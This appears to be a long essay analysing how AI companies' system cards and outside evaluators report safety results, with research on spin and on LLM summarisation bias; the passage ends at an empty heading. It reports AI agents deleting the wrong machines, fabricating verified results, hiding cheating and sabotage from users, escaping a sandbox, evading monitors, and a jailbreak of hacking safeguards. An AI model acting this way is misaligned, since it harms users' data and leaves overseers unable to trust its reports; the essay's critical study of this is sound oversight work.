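Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to check whether a draft of the alignment chapter misrepresented or left out anything important, and gave it access to many internal discussions. The review was favourable, though Anthropic thought its tone was slightly warmer than the model's list of concerns justified. An AI reviewing its successor is hardly independent, but it can compare a report with what the company knew, which outsiders can't do. However, Anthropic asked only about the alignment chapter, so the review didn't cover the executive summary, which leaves out AISI's figure.

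Simula also credits Anthropic with providing more information than OpenAI and Google on how its models compared with others and on whether test questions had leaked into the training data. It found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and considers the problem industry-wide.

### Relative and absolute figures in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI opens its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know. In the first, it says GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intend in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI admits this regression prominently but gives neither the old rate nor the new one there. In the second, it says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block "roughly ten times more" potentially harmful hacking activity than before.

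OpenAI therefore reports the bad news as an absolute level, without the size of the increase, and the good news as a relative increase, without the level. Both statements can be true, but the same results could have sounded much worse if OpenAI had written that unwanted actions had risen by some percentage while the safeguards blocked a small share of traffic.

The body of the card has a clearer example. To predict how Sol would behave after launch, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations and had Sol rewrite the final reply. It estimated that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. The two ways of describing the change are:

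Absolute change: 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 percentage points.

Relative change: 0.02 / 0.05 = 40 per cent.

In a million replies, the increase means about 700 violations instead of 500. Readers may be alarmed by "up 40 per cent" if they don't know how rare the problem was, or dismiss "up 0.02 points" if they don't know how many replies the model produces. OpenAI rightly gives the relative change and both rates, so readers can judge for themselves its conclusion that the increase doesn't materially change the model's overall risk.

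Whether a rate is low enough depends on how bad each case is. For coding agents, OpenAI focuses on actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran the destructive clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

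If an agent did something like this once in 10,000 tasks, it would do it 100 times in a million. That rate could be acceptable for a clumsy answer but not for a deleted machine. In the body, OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, especially on long tasks. The six points omit this advice, which would have been more useful than "absolute rates remain low".

### Averages that hide a bad category

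OpenAI also writes that Sol will produce "on average, about the same" amount of disallowed content as GPT-5.5. The same paragraph includes the increase in sexual content and a fall in disallowed mental-health replies from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. The two changes partly cancel out in an average, but better mental-health replies don't help a school that is worried about sexual content.

The same thing happens with monitorability, which is how well a second AI system can detect certain behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 are similar on average. Sol scored higher on some groups of tests and lower on others, including one in which the tools don't work or the task is impossible. In some of those runs, Sol noted in its reasoning that the tools had failed but presented unverified work as finished in its final answer. A monitor that could see only the reasoning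 missed this. Someone who reads only the average therefore wouldn't learn that it has become harder to catch the model overstating its success, which is one of the main reasons to monitor it. OpenAI explains this in the body of the card but doesn't mention monitorability in its six points.

Breaking results into more categories produces more false alarms, because each comparison can turn one up by chance. OpenAI flagged a change in disallowed content if there was less than a 10 per cent probability of seeing one that large by chance, and did not correct for the number of categories. This rule would flag about one in ten categories with no real change, and the rise in sexual content could be one of these. In its GPT-4 study of biological weapons, OpenAI applied a strict correction, which made a harmful effect harder to detect. The looser rule is more cautious in a safety test, since a false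 alarm usually does less harm than a missed regression.

### Not significant does not mean no change

On prompts that combine text with images, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 generally on par with earlier models and added that "minor regressions are not statistically significant". This means only that the test couldn't distinguish the regressions from chance, and a small test often can't detect even a large change. Many readers would wrongly take the statement to mean that the regressions aren't real.

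Suppose an old model fails on four of 200 safety prompts and a new model fails on eight of another 200. The failure rate has doubled, from 2 to 4 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

The 95 per cent interval around the two-point difference runs from about 1 point better to 5 points worse. It includes zero, so the change is not statistically significant, but it also includes a more than threefold rise in the failure rate.

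If the true rate had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, a test with 200 prompts per model would produce a significant result only about one time in five. The developer would need roughly 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A developer that ran only 200 and reported no significant regression would be telling the truth, but the test was likely to give that result even if the rate had doubled.

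Several small regressions can also add up. If failures rose from four to eight in each of five categories, none of the five changes would be significant. Across all five, the old model would have 20 failures in 1,000 prompts and the new one would have 40, and the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points worse. Someone who read "no significant regressions" after each category would miss a clear overall decline.

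It's better to publish the interval. A developer who wants to claim that a model has not become meaningfully worse should decide in advance how large a decline would matter, then show that the whole interval is below that limit. With a limit of one point, the 200-prompt test would not support the claim, because its interval includes a decline of five points.

Anthropic could have used the same wording as OpenAI for its self-harm result. The score fell from 70 to 54 per cent, with margins of error of 13 and 14 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent margins, the interval for the difference runs from about 35 points worse to 3 points better, so the drop is not significant by the usual test. Anthropic called it a regression anyway. Its policy experts had read the conversations and also found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall, with specific faults such as giving users a diagnosis that they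 hadn't mentioned. Calling the drop a regression was sensible despite the small test, because the qualitative evidence agreed with the scores.

### OpenAI's "most aligned model"

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model". Campsie and colleagues point out that this description is much harder to compare than a coding or maths score. It only ranks the model against OpenAI's other models. The most aligned of them may still misbehave often, so readers also need the rate of misbehaviour.

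The lower rate of rule-breaking in the Astra card supports the claim, but Astra can also fail tests undetected when told to, which complicates the claim. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Astra "radically better" than GPT-5.6 Sol at this general kind of deception, and finds that frightening.

The GPT-5.6 card contained earlier signs. OpenAI measured how often a model could obey instructions about the form of its private reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A high score is a warning because a model that can control its reasoning might be able to hide things in it. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4 per cent. The rate had more than tripled but was still very low.

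The two findings about Astra are compatible, but the second affects how far readers can rely on the first. Suppose an old model misbehaves ten times in a test and the monitors catch nine. A new model misbehaves twelve times, but the monitors catch only six because its behaviour is harder to detect. Recorded misbehaviour has fallen by a third, while actual misbehaviour has risen by a fifth. Nothing shows that this happened with Astra, but a reader who sees "most aligned" should also learn how well the monitors work, preferably in the same paragraph.

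### The Fable 5.1 card

Anthropic came closer to this in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the executive summary, Anthropic says it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations have made it less certain.

The same summary includes several other unwelcome findings. Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. During external testing, it exploited a flaw in the sandbox meant to contain it and read files outside. It is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling its own reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

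Anthropic's June summary had already called the risk "low", so the new rating of "low rather than very low" would have confused anyone who had read only that summary. To them, it would have looked like a correction of something Anthropic had never said. A change in a rating is clear only if each summary uses the same words as the body.

The September summary also covers a test that had partly failed. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should instead treat the model as over the threshold until it can show otherwise. His argument seems right for a safety threshold, but the summary included the information readers needed to dispute Anthropic's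 classification.

Even this summary has an average that hides bad categories. Anthropic writes that in long conversations Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, "with some differences". By Mowshowitz's account, safe responses about biological weapons fell from 94 per cent for Fable 5 to 73 per cent for Fable 5.1 on the API. On claude.ai, where the system prompt helps, they fell only from 92 to 89 per cent. Safe responses on tracking and surveillance fell from 96 to 73 per cent. Mowshowitz still considers the model's everyday safety "basically fine". Anthropic does tell readers that it discusses the differences later in the card, but the phrase "some differences" gives them little reason to look there.

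## Do flattering summaries mislead people, and do AI systems write them?

Phrases such as "some differences" and "absolute rates remain low" do harm only if they change what readers believe. Medical researchers have tested whether spin has this effect by showing people the same study with and without it, then asking how well they think the treatment works.

### How often medical papers spin a disappointing result

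Before a clinical trial begins, researchers normally choose a primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. If the treatment shows no statistically significant benefit on that measure, the results on some other measures may still look good, and the researchers can emphasize those in their paper.

Isabelle Boutron, an epidemiologist in Paris, and her colleagues counted such cases for a 2010 paper in the medical journal JAMA. According to *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*, they found that 72 of 205 trials published in December 2006 had no significant result on the primary outcome. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that there was spin in 49 of the 72 abstracts (68 per cent) and 44 of the main texts (61 per cent). A third of the abstracts had a high level of spin in their conclusions,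 compared with about a quarter of the main texts.

A later review of 93 heart trials, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, found spin in 11 per cent of titles, 48 per cent of abstract conclusions and 54 per cent of main-text conclusions. Doctors who read past the abstract would often have found spin there too. In the Anthropic and OpenAI system cards, however, the body was usually more candid than the summary, so reading on does help.

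Researchers seem more likely to spin disappointing results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found that missing the primary outcome was the only factor that independently predicted spin in these blood cancer trials, although the estimate was very imprecise. Peer reviewers may not catch much of it. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which reviewers missed the spin in nearly 80 per cent of papers, and 15 per cent of reviewers asked for spin to be added.

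### What spin does to readers

In 2014, Boutron's group tested how flattering summaries affect clinicians. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcomes and wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original length. One original concluded that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its rival, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective". Both gave the same figures for the primary outcome.

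The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports a study in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract, and half of the clinicians read a spun version. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 1.35. The effect is modest and could be close to zero. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some may have sensed a problem and still thought better of the treatment.

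The effects were larger among patients. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran a separate trial for each kind of research, with 300 readers in each. The readers were members of an online health community, nearly all of them patients, and each read one news story about a drug.

| Research in the news story | Rating with spin | Rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
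|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early human trial, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences probably overstate the effect of removing spin alone. Where several stories covered the same study, the researchers picked the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the neutral versions, for example that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. Such a warning would lower readers' hopes by itself, but a good journalist would have included it, so the comparison between bad and good reporting is still fair. A more serious worry is that only about 1 per cent of the people invited finished the study, so those who did may not be typical.

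One trial did find a condition in which spin made no detectable difference. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts about them. In all four, Naranex beat Bulofil by 1.31 points on a disability scale. The abstracts differed in whether this result was statistically significant (p = 0.04) or narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and in whether they contained spin. The 297 people who completed the study, mostly students in France, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Naranex was better.

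When the result was not significant, the median answer was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the result was significant, the median was 7, the top of the scale, with or without spin. Spin couldn't raise that median any further, so the trial doesn't show that spin is harmless when a result is significant.

The answer of 1 is strange too. A difference of 1.31 points with p = 0.06 is some evidence, though weak, that Naranex is better, yet the typical reader of the neutral abstract flatly rejected the idea. The abstract had stressed that there was "no statistically significant difference", and people seem to have read this as "no difference". Readers could make the same mistake with OpenAI's remark that minor regressions in GPT-5.6 "are not statistically significant", and there the mistake would favour the company.

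Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial*, ran a similar experiment on physiotherapists in Indian hospitals and clinics, using two versions of one abstract. In a blog post about the trial, *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, they report that most readers of the original version didn't spot the spin. Readers of the original were moderately more confident in the treatment than readers of the other version.

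All of these trials measured opinions. A doctor who rates a drug 0.71 points higher might still not prescribe it, and the effect of spin on decisions has been studied much less. Of the 35 reports covered by *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, two examined effects on readers, and only one of those examined effects on decisions.

### From medical abstracts to system cards

None of these trials used an AI evaluation, so applying them to system cards takes some guesswork.

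The effect could be larger for AI. The clinicians were experienced researchers, and the abstracts gave them the figures they needed to see through the spin. Many people who read about a new model are not experts in testing, and a launch post may leave out the old failure rate or the harness used for a rival. But the effect could also be smaller, because readers expect a company to praise its own product and may discount what it says, while an abstract in a medical journal has more authority.

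There is some evidence from real cases, since journalists at Ars Technica and TNW repeated flattering claims from Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements. Similarly, in medicine, Boutron and colleagues cite an analysis of 534 press releases that identified the press release as the main source of spin in health news. If the same is true of AI, correcting the announcement would do more good than correcting the articles about it.

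So flattering summaries very probably mislead some readers of AI reports. We can't infer from the medical trials how many readers are misled, or how often a customer or an official makes a worse decision as a result.

### When a chatbot writes the summary

Few people will read a 30,700-word system card, but they can easily ask a chatbot to summarize it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how well ten models summarize scientific papers by comparing 4,900 of their summaries with the original abstracts and articles.

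They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: turning a finding about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, putting a past result into the present tense, and turning a result into a recommendation. In one of the originals, patients who had hip or knee replacements for osteoarthritis got more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations, and left out the 90-day limit and the osteoarthritis.

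Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained one, for the four newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
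| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more, but they present the comparison as a guess and didn't test it.

They also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The AI summaries were reported as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad conclusions, which overstates the difference a little. The figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change when an outcome is common. For example, ChatGPT-4o's increase from 20 abstracts to 65 is a factor of 3.25, but the odds rise by a factor of 7.4.

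Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted hardly matter. One summary said coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat where the original said it "did not", which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't check whether the broader claims were true.

In a dangerous-capability test, though, the same small change could matter a great deal. A chatbot tidying up the grammar could change "The model did not complete the attack in ten attempts", which describes one test with one harness, to "The model cannot complete the attack", which is a safety claim.

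These results are old and show no steady trend, so it would be rash to use them to predict how a 2026 model would behave. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models in March 2025. With the plain request, the number of broad summaries rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

### When the original is already spun

A chatbot that summarises a launch post starts from a text that may already be flattering. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by giving 22 models the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial on clinicians and asking the same questions. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all are now out of date.

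On average, the models rated a treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. For the clinicians, the difference was 0.71.

One pair of abstracts concerned an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The neutral version reported that, among all the women in the trial, doctors detected disease in 21.8 per cent with the addition and 19.9 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. The spun version led with the result for women whose earlier tests had been only mildly abnormal, 14.4 per cent compared with 11.4 per cent, and called the increase "clinically meaningful". OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini rated the treatment 7 out of 10 when given the spun version and 3 when given the neutral one.

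When Yun and colleagues asked the models whether an abstract contained spin, they were right 67 per cent of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 per cent. But even the models that were good at detecting spin were influenced by it more than the clinicians were.

The figure of 3.38 may exaggerate how easily flattering wording misleads the models. The neutral abstracts stated outright that the treatment was no better, so a model that accepts every stated conclusion will score the two versions very differently. The average difference was 1.99 on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. In both sets, the models relied heavily on the wording when they should have given more weight to the numbers.

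Yun and colleagues then had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models rated the treatments based on these rewrites, scoring them 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract had been spun. The spin therefore carried over into the rewrites, but the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting had made it worse. It also couldn't show how far the rewrites would mislead a patient, because no human read them.

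### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent's account of its own work is harder to check than a summary of a published paper, because often nobody else has seen what the agent did. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that it has seen the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results during internal use. OpenAI says the absolute rates of such behaviour "remain low", but doesn't say how often the model fabricated results.

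In one of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft of a research paper to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this wasn't true. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had just filled in the expected answer. A reader of the draft would have had no reason to doubt the claim without that challenge.

The results for ordinary ChatGPT conversations were better. OpenAI used the same kind of replayed conversations as in its disallowed-content forecasts, and predicted that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty about 10 per cent less often. The 30 per cent figure is rough, because when OpenAI used the method to estimate GPT-5.5's known rates of such behaviour, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI compared two simulations, which should cancel out part of that error.

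OpenAI found that serious unwanted actions had become more common in coding work, but it didn't say how many of them involved false reports. This is consistent with the ChatGPT finding, because a chat reply is short, while a coding agent may work for hours on a task that turns out to be impossible. Someone who uses Sol for research therefore shouldn't be very reassured by the ChatGPT figure.

The UK's AISI tested this kind of situation with ImpossibleMLEBench, in which a model is given machine-learning tasks and told to aim for impossibly good scores. By OpenAI's account, Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its solution for the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. AISI also gave Sol records of work that already contained sabotage, as it did with Mythos 5. Sol continued the sabotage in only about 1 per cent of runs, but in 76 per cent of those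 it thought about the sabotage without telling the user.

Both tests were built to tempt Sol, so they are weak evidence of how often it misleads people in normal use. But they rule out an innocent explanation in some cases, because Sol's own reasoning contained the accurate version. Sol may not be unusual in this, since Anthropic's September card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

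Developers already use AI models to grade tests, and Anthropic had one review a chapter of a system card. If an agent running an evaluation encounters a broken tool and writes "verified" anyway, the error could end up in a published report even if no one at the company meant to mislead.

### Why models overstate results

Training is probably part of the reason. Developers commonly adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and people may prefer a confident answer to a careful one. Peters and Chin-Yee cite studies in which this kind of training made models more helpful but also overconfident, or less likely to express doubt. Their own evidence is weak because it comes from a single model. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models.

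Something similar could happen with agents. If the grader used in training can't distinguish a verified result from a false claim of one, both earn the same reward, and the false claim takes less work. OpenAI's explanation for Sol is slightly different. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort is partly responsible, and says that instructions that stress persistence can make the problem worse. An instruction such as "don't stop until it works" may therefore make a false report of success more likely.

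Shortening a text also removes caveats, though the headline score will nearly always stay in. Suppose a warning in the body of a system card has an 80 per cent chance of being kept each time someone condenses the text. After an executive summary, a launch post and a chatbot's digest of the launch post, the chance that the warning is still there is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented, and real losses are unlikely to be independent.

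But shortening can't be the whole explanation, because the Journal Watch experts condensed the same articles as the models without significantly broadening their claims. They were specialists writing for other specialists, and presumably knew which conditions their readers would need.

### Prompts and checks that help

The best prompt in the study by Yun and colleagues told the model to decide whether an abstract contained spin before judging the treatment. This cut the average effect of spin from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model which abstracts contained spin cut it to 1.94, and reminding the model of its own earlier answer about spin cut it to 2.59. On the second set of abstracts, reminding the model of its answer didn't help, and the two-step prompt helped less than it had on the first set.

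A smaller gap doesn't always mean a more accurate judgement, because a model primed to look for spin might also mark down sound results. In the colposcopy example, the two-step prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of the spun abstract from 7 to 4, but it also lowered that of the neutral abstract from 3 to 2.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a summary drawing an overly broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower when the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, was set to 0 rather than 0.7. Ordinary chat apps often don't let users change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make their models report results in the past tense. This sounds sensible, but they didn't test it.

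With agents, what the checker can see matters most. AISI found that monitoring systems remained effective when they could read Sol's reasoning, but were much less reliable when they could see only its actions. In OpenAI's tests with broken tools, some false claims appeared only in Sol's final answer, so a checker needs to compare the answer with the reasoning. In the case of the equation, the evidence was in the script, and a colleague would have learned more by asking for the script and rerunning it than by asking whether the result was verified.

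People who publish AI-written summaries can check them claim by claim, just like any other summary, and then make the second pass for omissions. Preregistration also helps, because the checker then knows which result should come first.

A chatbot given only the launch post can't report a regression that the post left out, so it's better to give it the full system card. Yun and colleagues' results suggest asking it to list what got worse and which tests broke down before asking about safety. They tested their prompts on medical abstracts of a few hundred words, so it's unknown how well this would work on a 300-page card.

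## How independent are outside evaluators in what they publish?

A reader who doubts a company's account of its own model can look for a report by an outside evaluator. But outside evaluators need the company's permission to test a model before its release, and companies attach conditions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's conditions for outside testers and prints extracts from its contracts. After testers sign a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI lets them use an early version of the model, sometimes with fewer safeguards or with its private reasoning visible. OpenAI offers every tester compensation, either as money or as free use of its models, though some decline it. It says that compensation never depends on the results. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything.

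The extracts define confidential information broadly, covering unreleased models, everything they produce, including what testers discover by using them, and even the terms of the contract. A tester might therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about these conditions. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extract on publication doesn't limit OpenAI's approval to those grounds.

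Anthropic had broadly similar arrangements in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's outside testers could publish independently after the company had reviewed the text and possibly redacted parts of it.

These terms can affect a report even when every sentence in it is true. A tester given only the version with safeguards can truthfully write that the model gave no dangerous help. A tester given three days can truthfully write that they found no serious flaw in that time. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to choose milder words, even if the fee is fixed.

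METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its website lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR depends on the companies' goodwill for an early look at the leading American models. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made the general point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

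### What an audit card would tell readers

Readers can allow for these conditions only if they know about them. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card", a structured statement of how the evaluation came about. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. For each of the card's six features, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations.

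Staufer and colleagues then checked 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each feature 0 if the report gave no information on it, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it gave a full account.

| Feature | What the card should explain | Average score | Reports with any information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 | 12 of 20 |
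| Scope | What they tested and why | 1.25 | 20 |
| Method | How they tested it and what the scores mean | 1.15 | 20 |
| Access | Kind of access, time, computing and funds | 0.35 | 7 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | 3 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 | 18 |

The two lowest scores are for the features that would tell readers most about independence, and outside evaluators did no better on them than developers. All seven of the outside evaluators' reports, from Apollo Research, METR and government institutes, scored zero on integrity. The only three reports that gave any information about it came from the developers Cohere and Google.

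The scores are the researchers' own judgements on a coarse scale. They measure only how much a report discloses, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it. But a zero is hard to dispute when a report doesn't mention who paid for it.

### METR's notes on independence

METR has since filled part of this gap. In its reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), METR includes a "note on independence" disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

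Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report: details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato said none of these cuts changed METR's conclusions or tone.

There is no reason to doubt that, but the cuts left readers with less information. The checklist was a set of questions about the model that OpenAI answered. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Readers can't fully judge whether that added confidence was justified.

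In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

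That right matters even though OpenAI apparently didn't use it. METR's conclusion that the model was below the Critical threshold rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion. OpenAI had little reason to do so because the conclusion was reassuring, but publishing an alarming one based on the same scores would have depended on OpenAI keeping to an informal understanding.

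METR had more freedom in a pilot earlier that year, in which several companies answered questions about their internal use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the report as a whole didn't need the companies' approval. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could also withdraw without a public announcement at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information.

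Silent withdrawal is a form of selective reporting. Suppose five companies join an exercise like this and the one with the worst results leaves. The report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. If readers knew a fifth company had started, they could at least ask why it left.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A company can influence a report without blocking anything. During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate.

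Reuters reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they could have reported accurately on the transcripts they had without having the more complete set.

Even six days was short for the amount of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers' admission that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. (Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

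OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They added that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting.

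The researchers changed the emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from the company they were investigating. This is probably the clearest evidence of how dependence on access affects a report, because emphasis and tone are what make a summary flattering. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Some of the changes may have made the report fairer, but readers can't tell because they have only the final text.

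### Reviewing a report with the redactions in view

METR has a different role when it reviews a developer's own risk report. In summer 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotaging work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

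Suppose a public report reads "We consider this risk low because", followed by a black bar. Readers can't tell whether the bar covers strong evidence, weak evidence or an awkward exception. A reviewer who has read the passage can tell them whether it supports the claim without revealing what it says. This lets the developer keep a secret but makes it harder to use the redaction to hide a contrary result.

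METR did the same for the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its review (METR, 2026) has a section on Anthropic's argument and the redactions planned for the public version. METR reviewed two versions of the report and explained in an appendix how its reviews differed.

Reviewers can also disagree with a developer in public. METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI automating research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. There, METR counts five passages missing from the public report and tries to mark each place where non-public evidence affected its view.

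These reviews are still not independent tests, because the developer chooses the argument and supplies most of the evidence. METR acknowledged in 2025 that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. Even a reviewer who can judge redacted passages cannot judge a bad result that the developer never wrote down.

### When the developer summarises the outsider

Developers often filter outside evaluators' findings a second time when they choose which ones to quote in their system cards, where most readers see the findings. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant.

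Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) compares OpenAI's claims about GPT-5.5 with AISI's findings. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the model's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said that it had addressed the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But AISI had not been able to test that version properly.

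Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's claim appears to concern attacks that somebody had already found and confirmed. Blocking those doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find another. Anyone who read only OpenAI's claim would think the vulnerability was fixed, and would have to read the other account to learn that the team that found it hadn't been able to check the fix.

Outside testers took part in OpenAI's campaigns, although OpenAI organised them and reported the results. Transformer therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe to release. The case also shows how much the time allowed for testing matters. If AISI had had only five hours, it might have truthfully reported that it found no universal jailbreak.

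Similarly, Anthropic left out METR's uncertainty when it described METR's findings as "consistent" with its own conclusion about Mythos 5. The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to write, or at least approve, the summary in the system card. At present, the developer usually approves what the evaluator publishes.

### What the companies promised in September 2026

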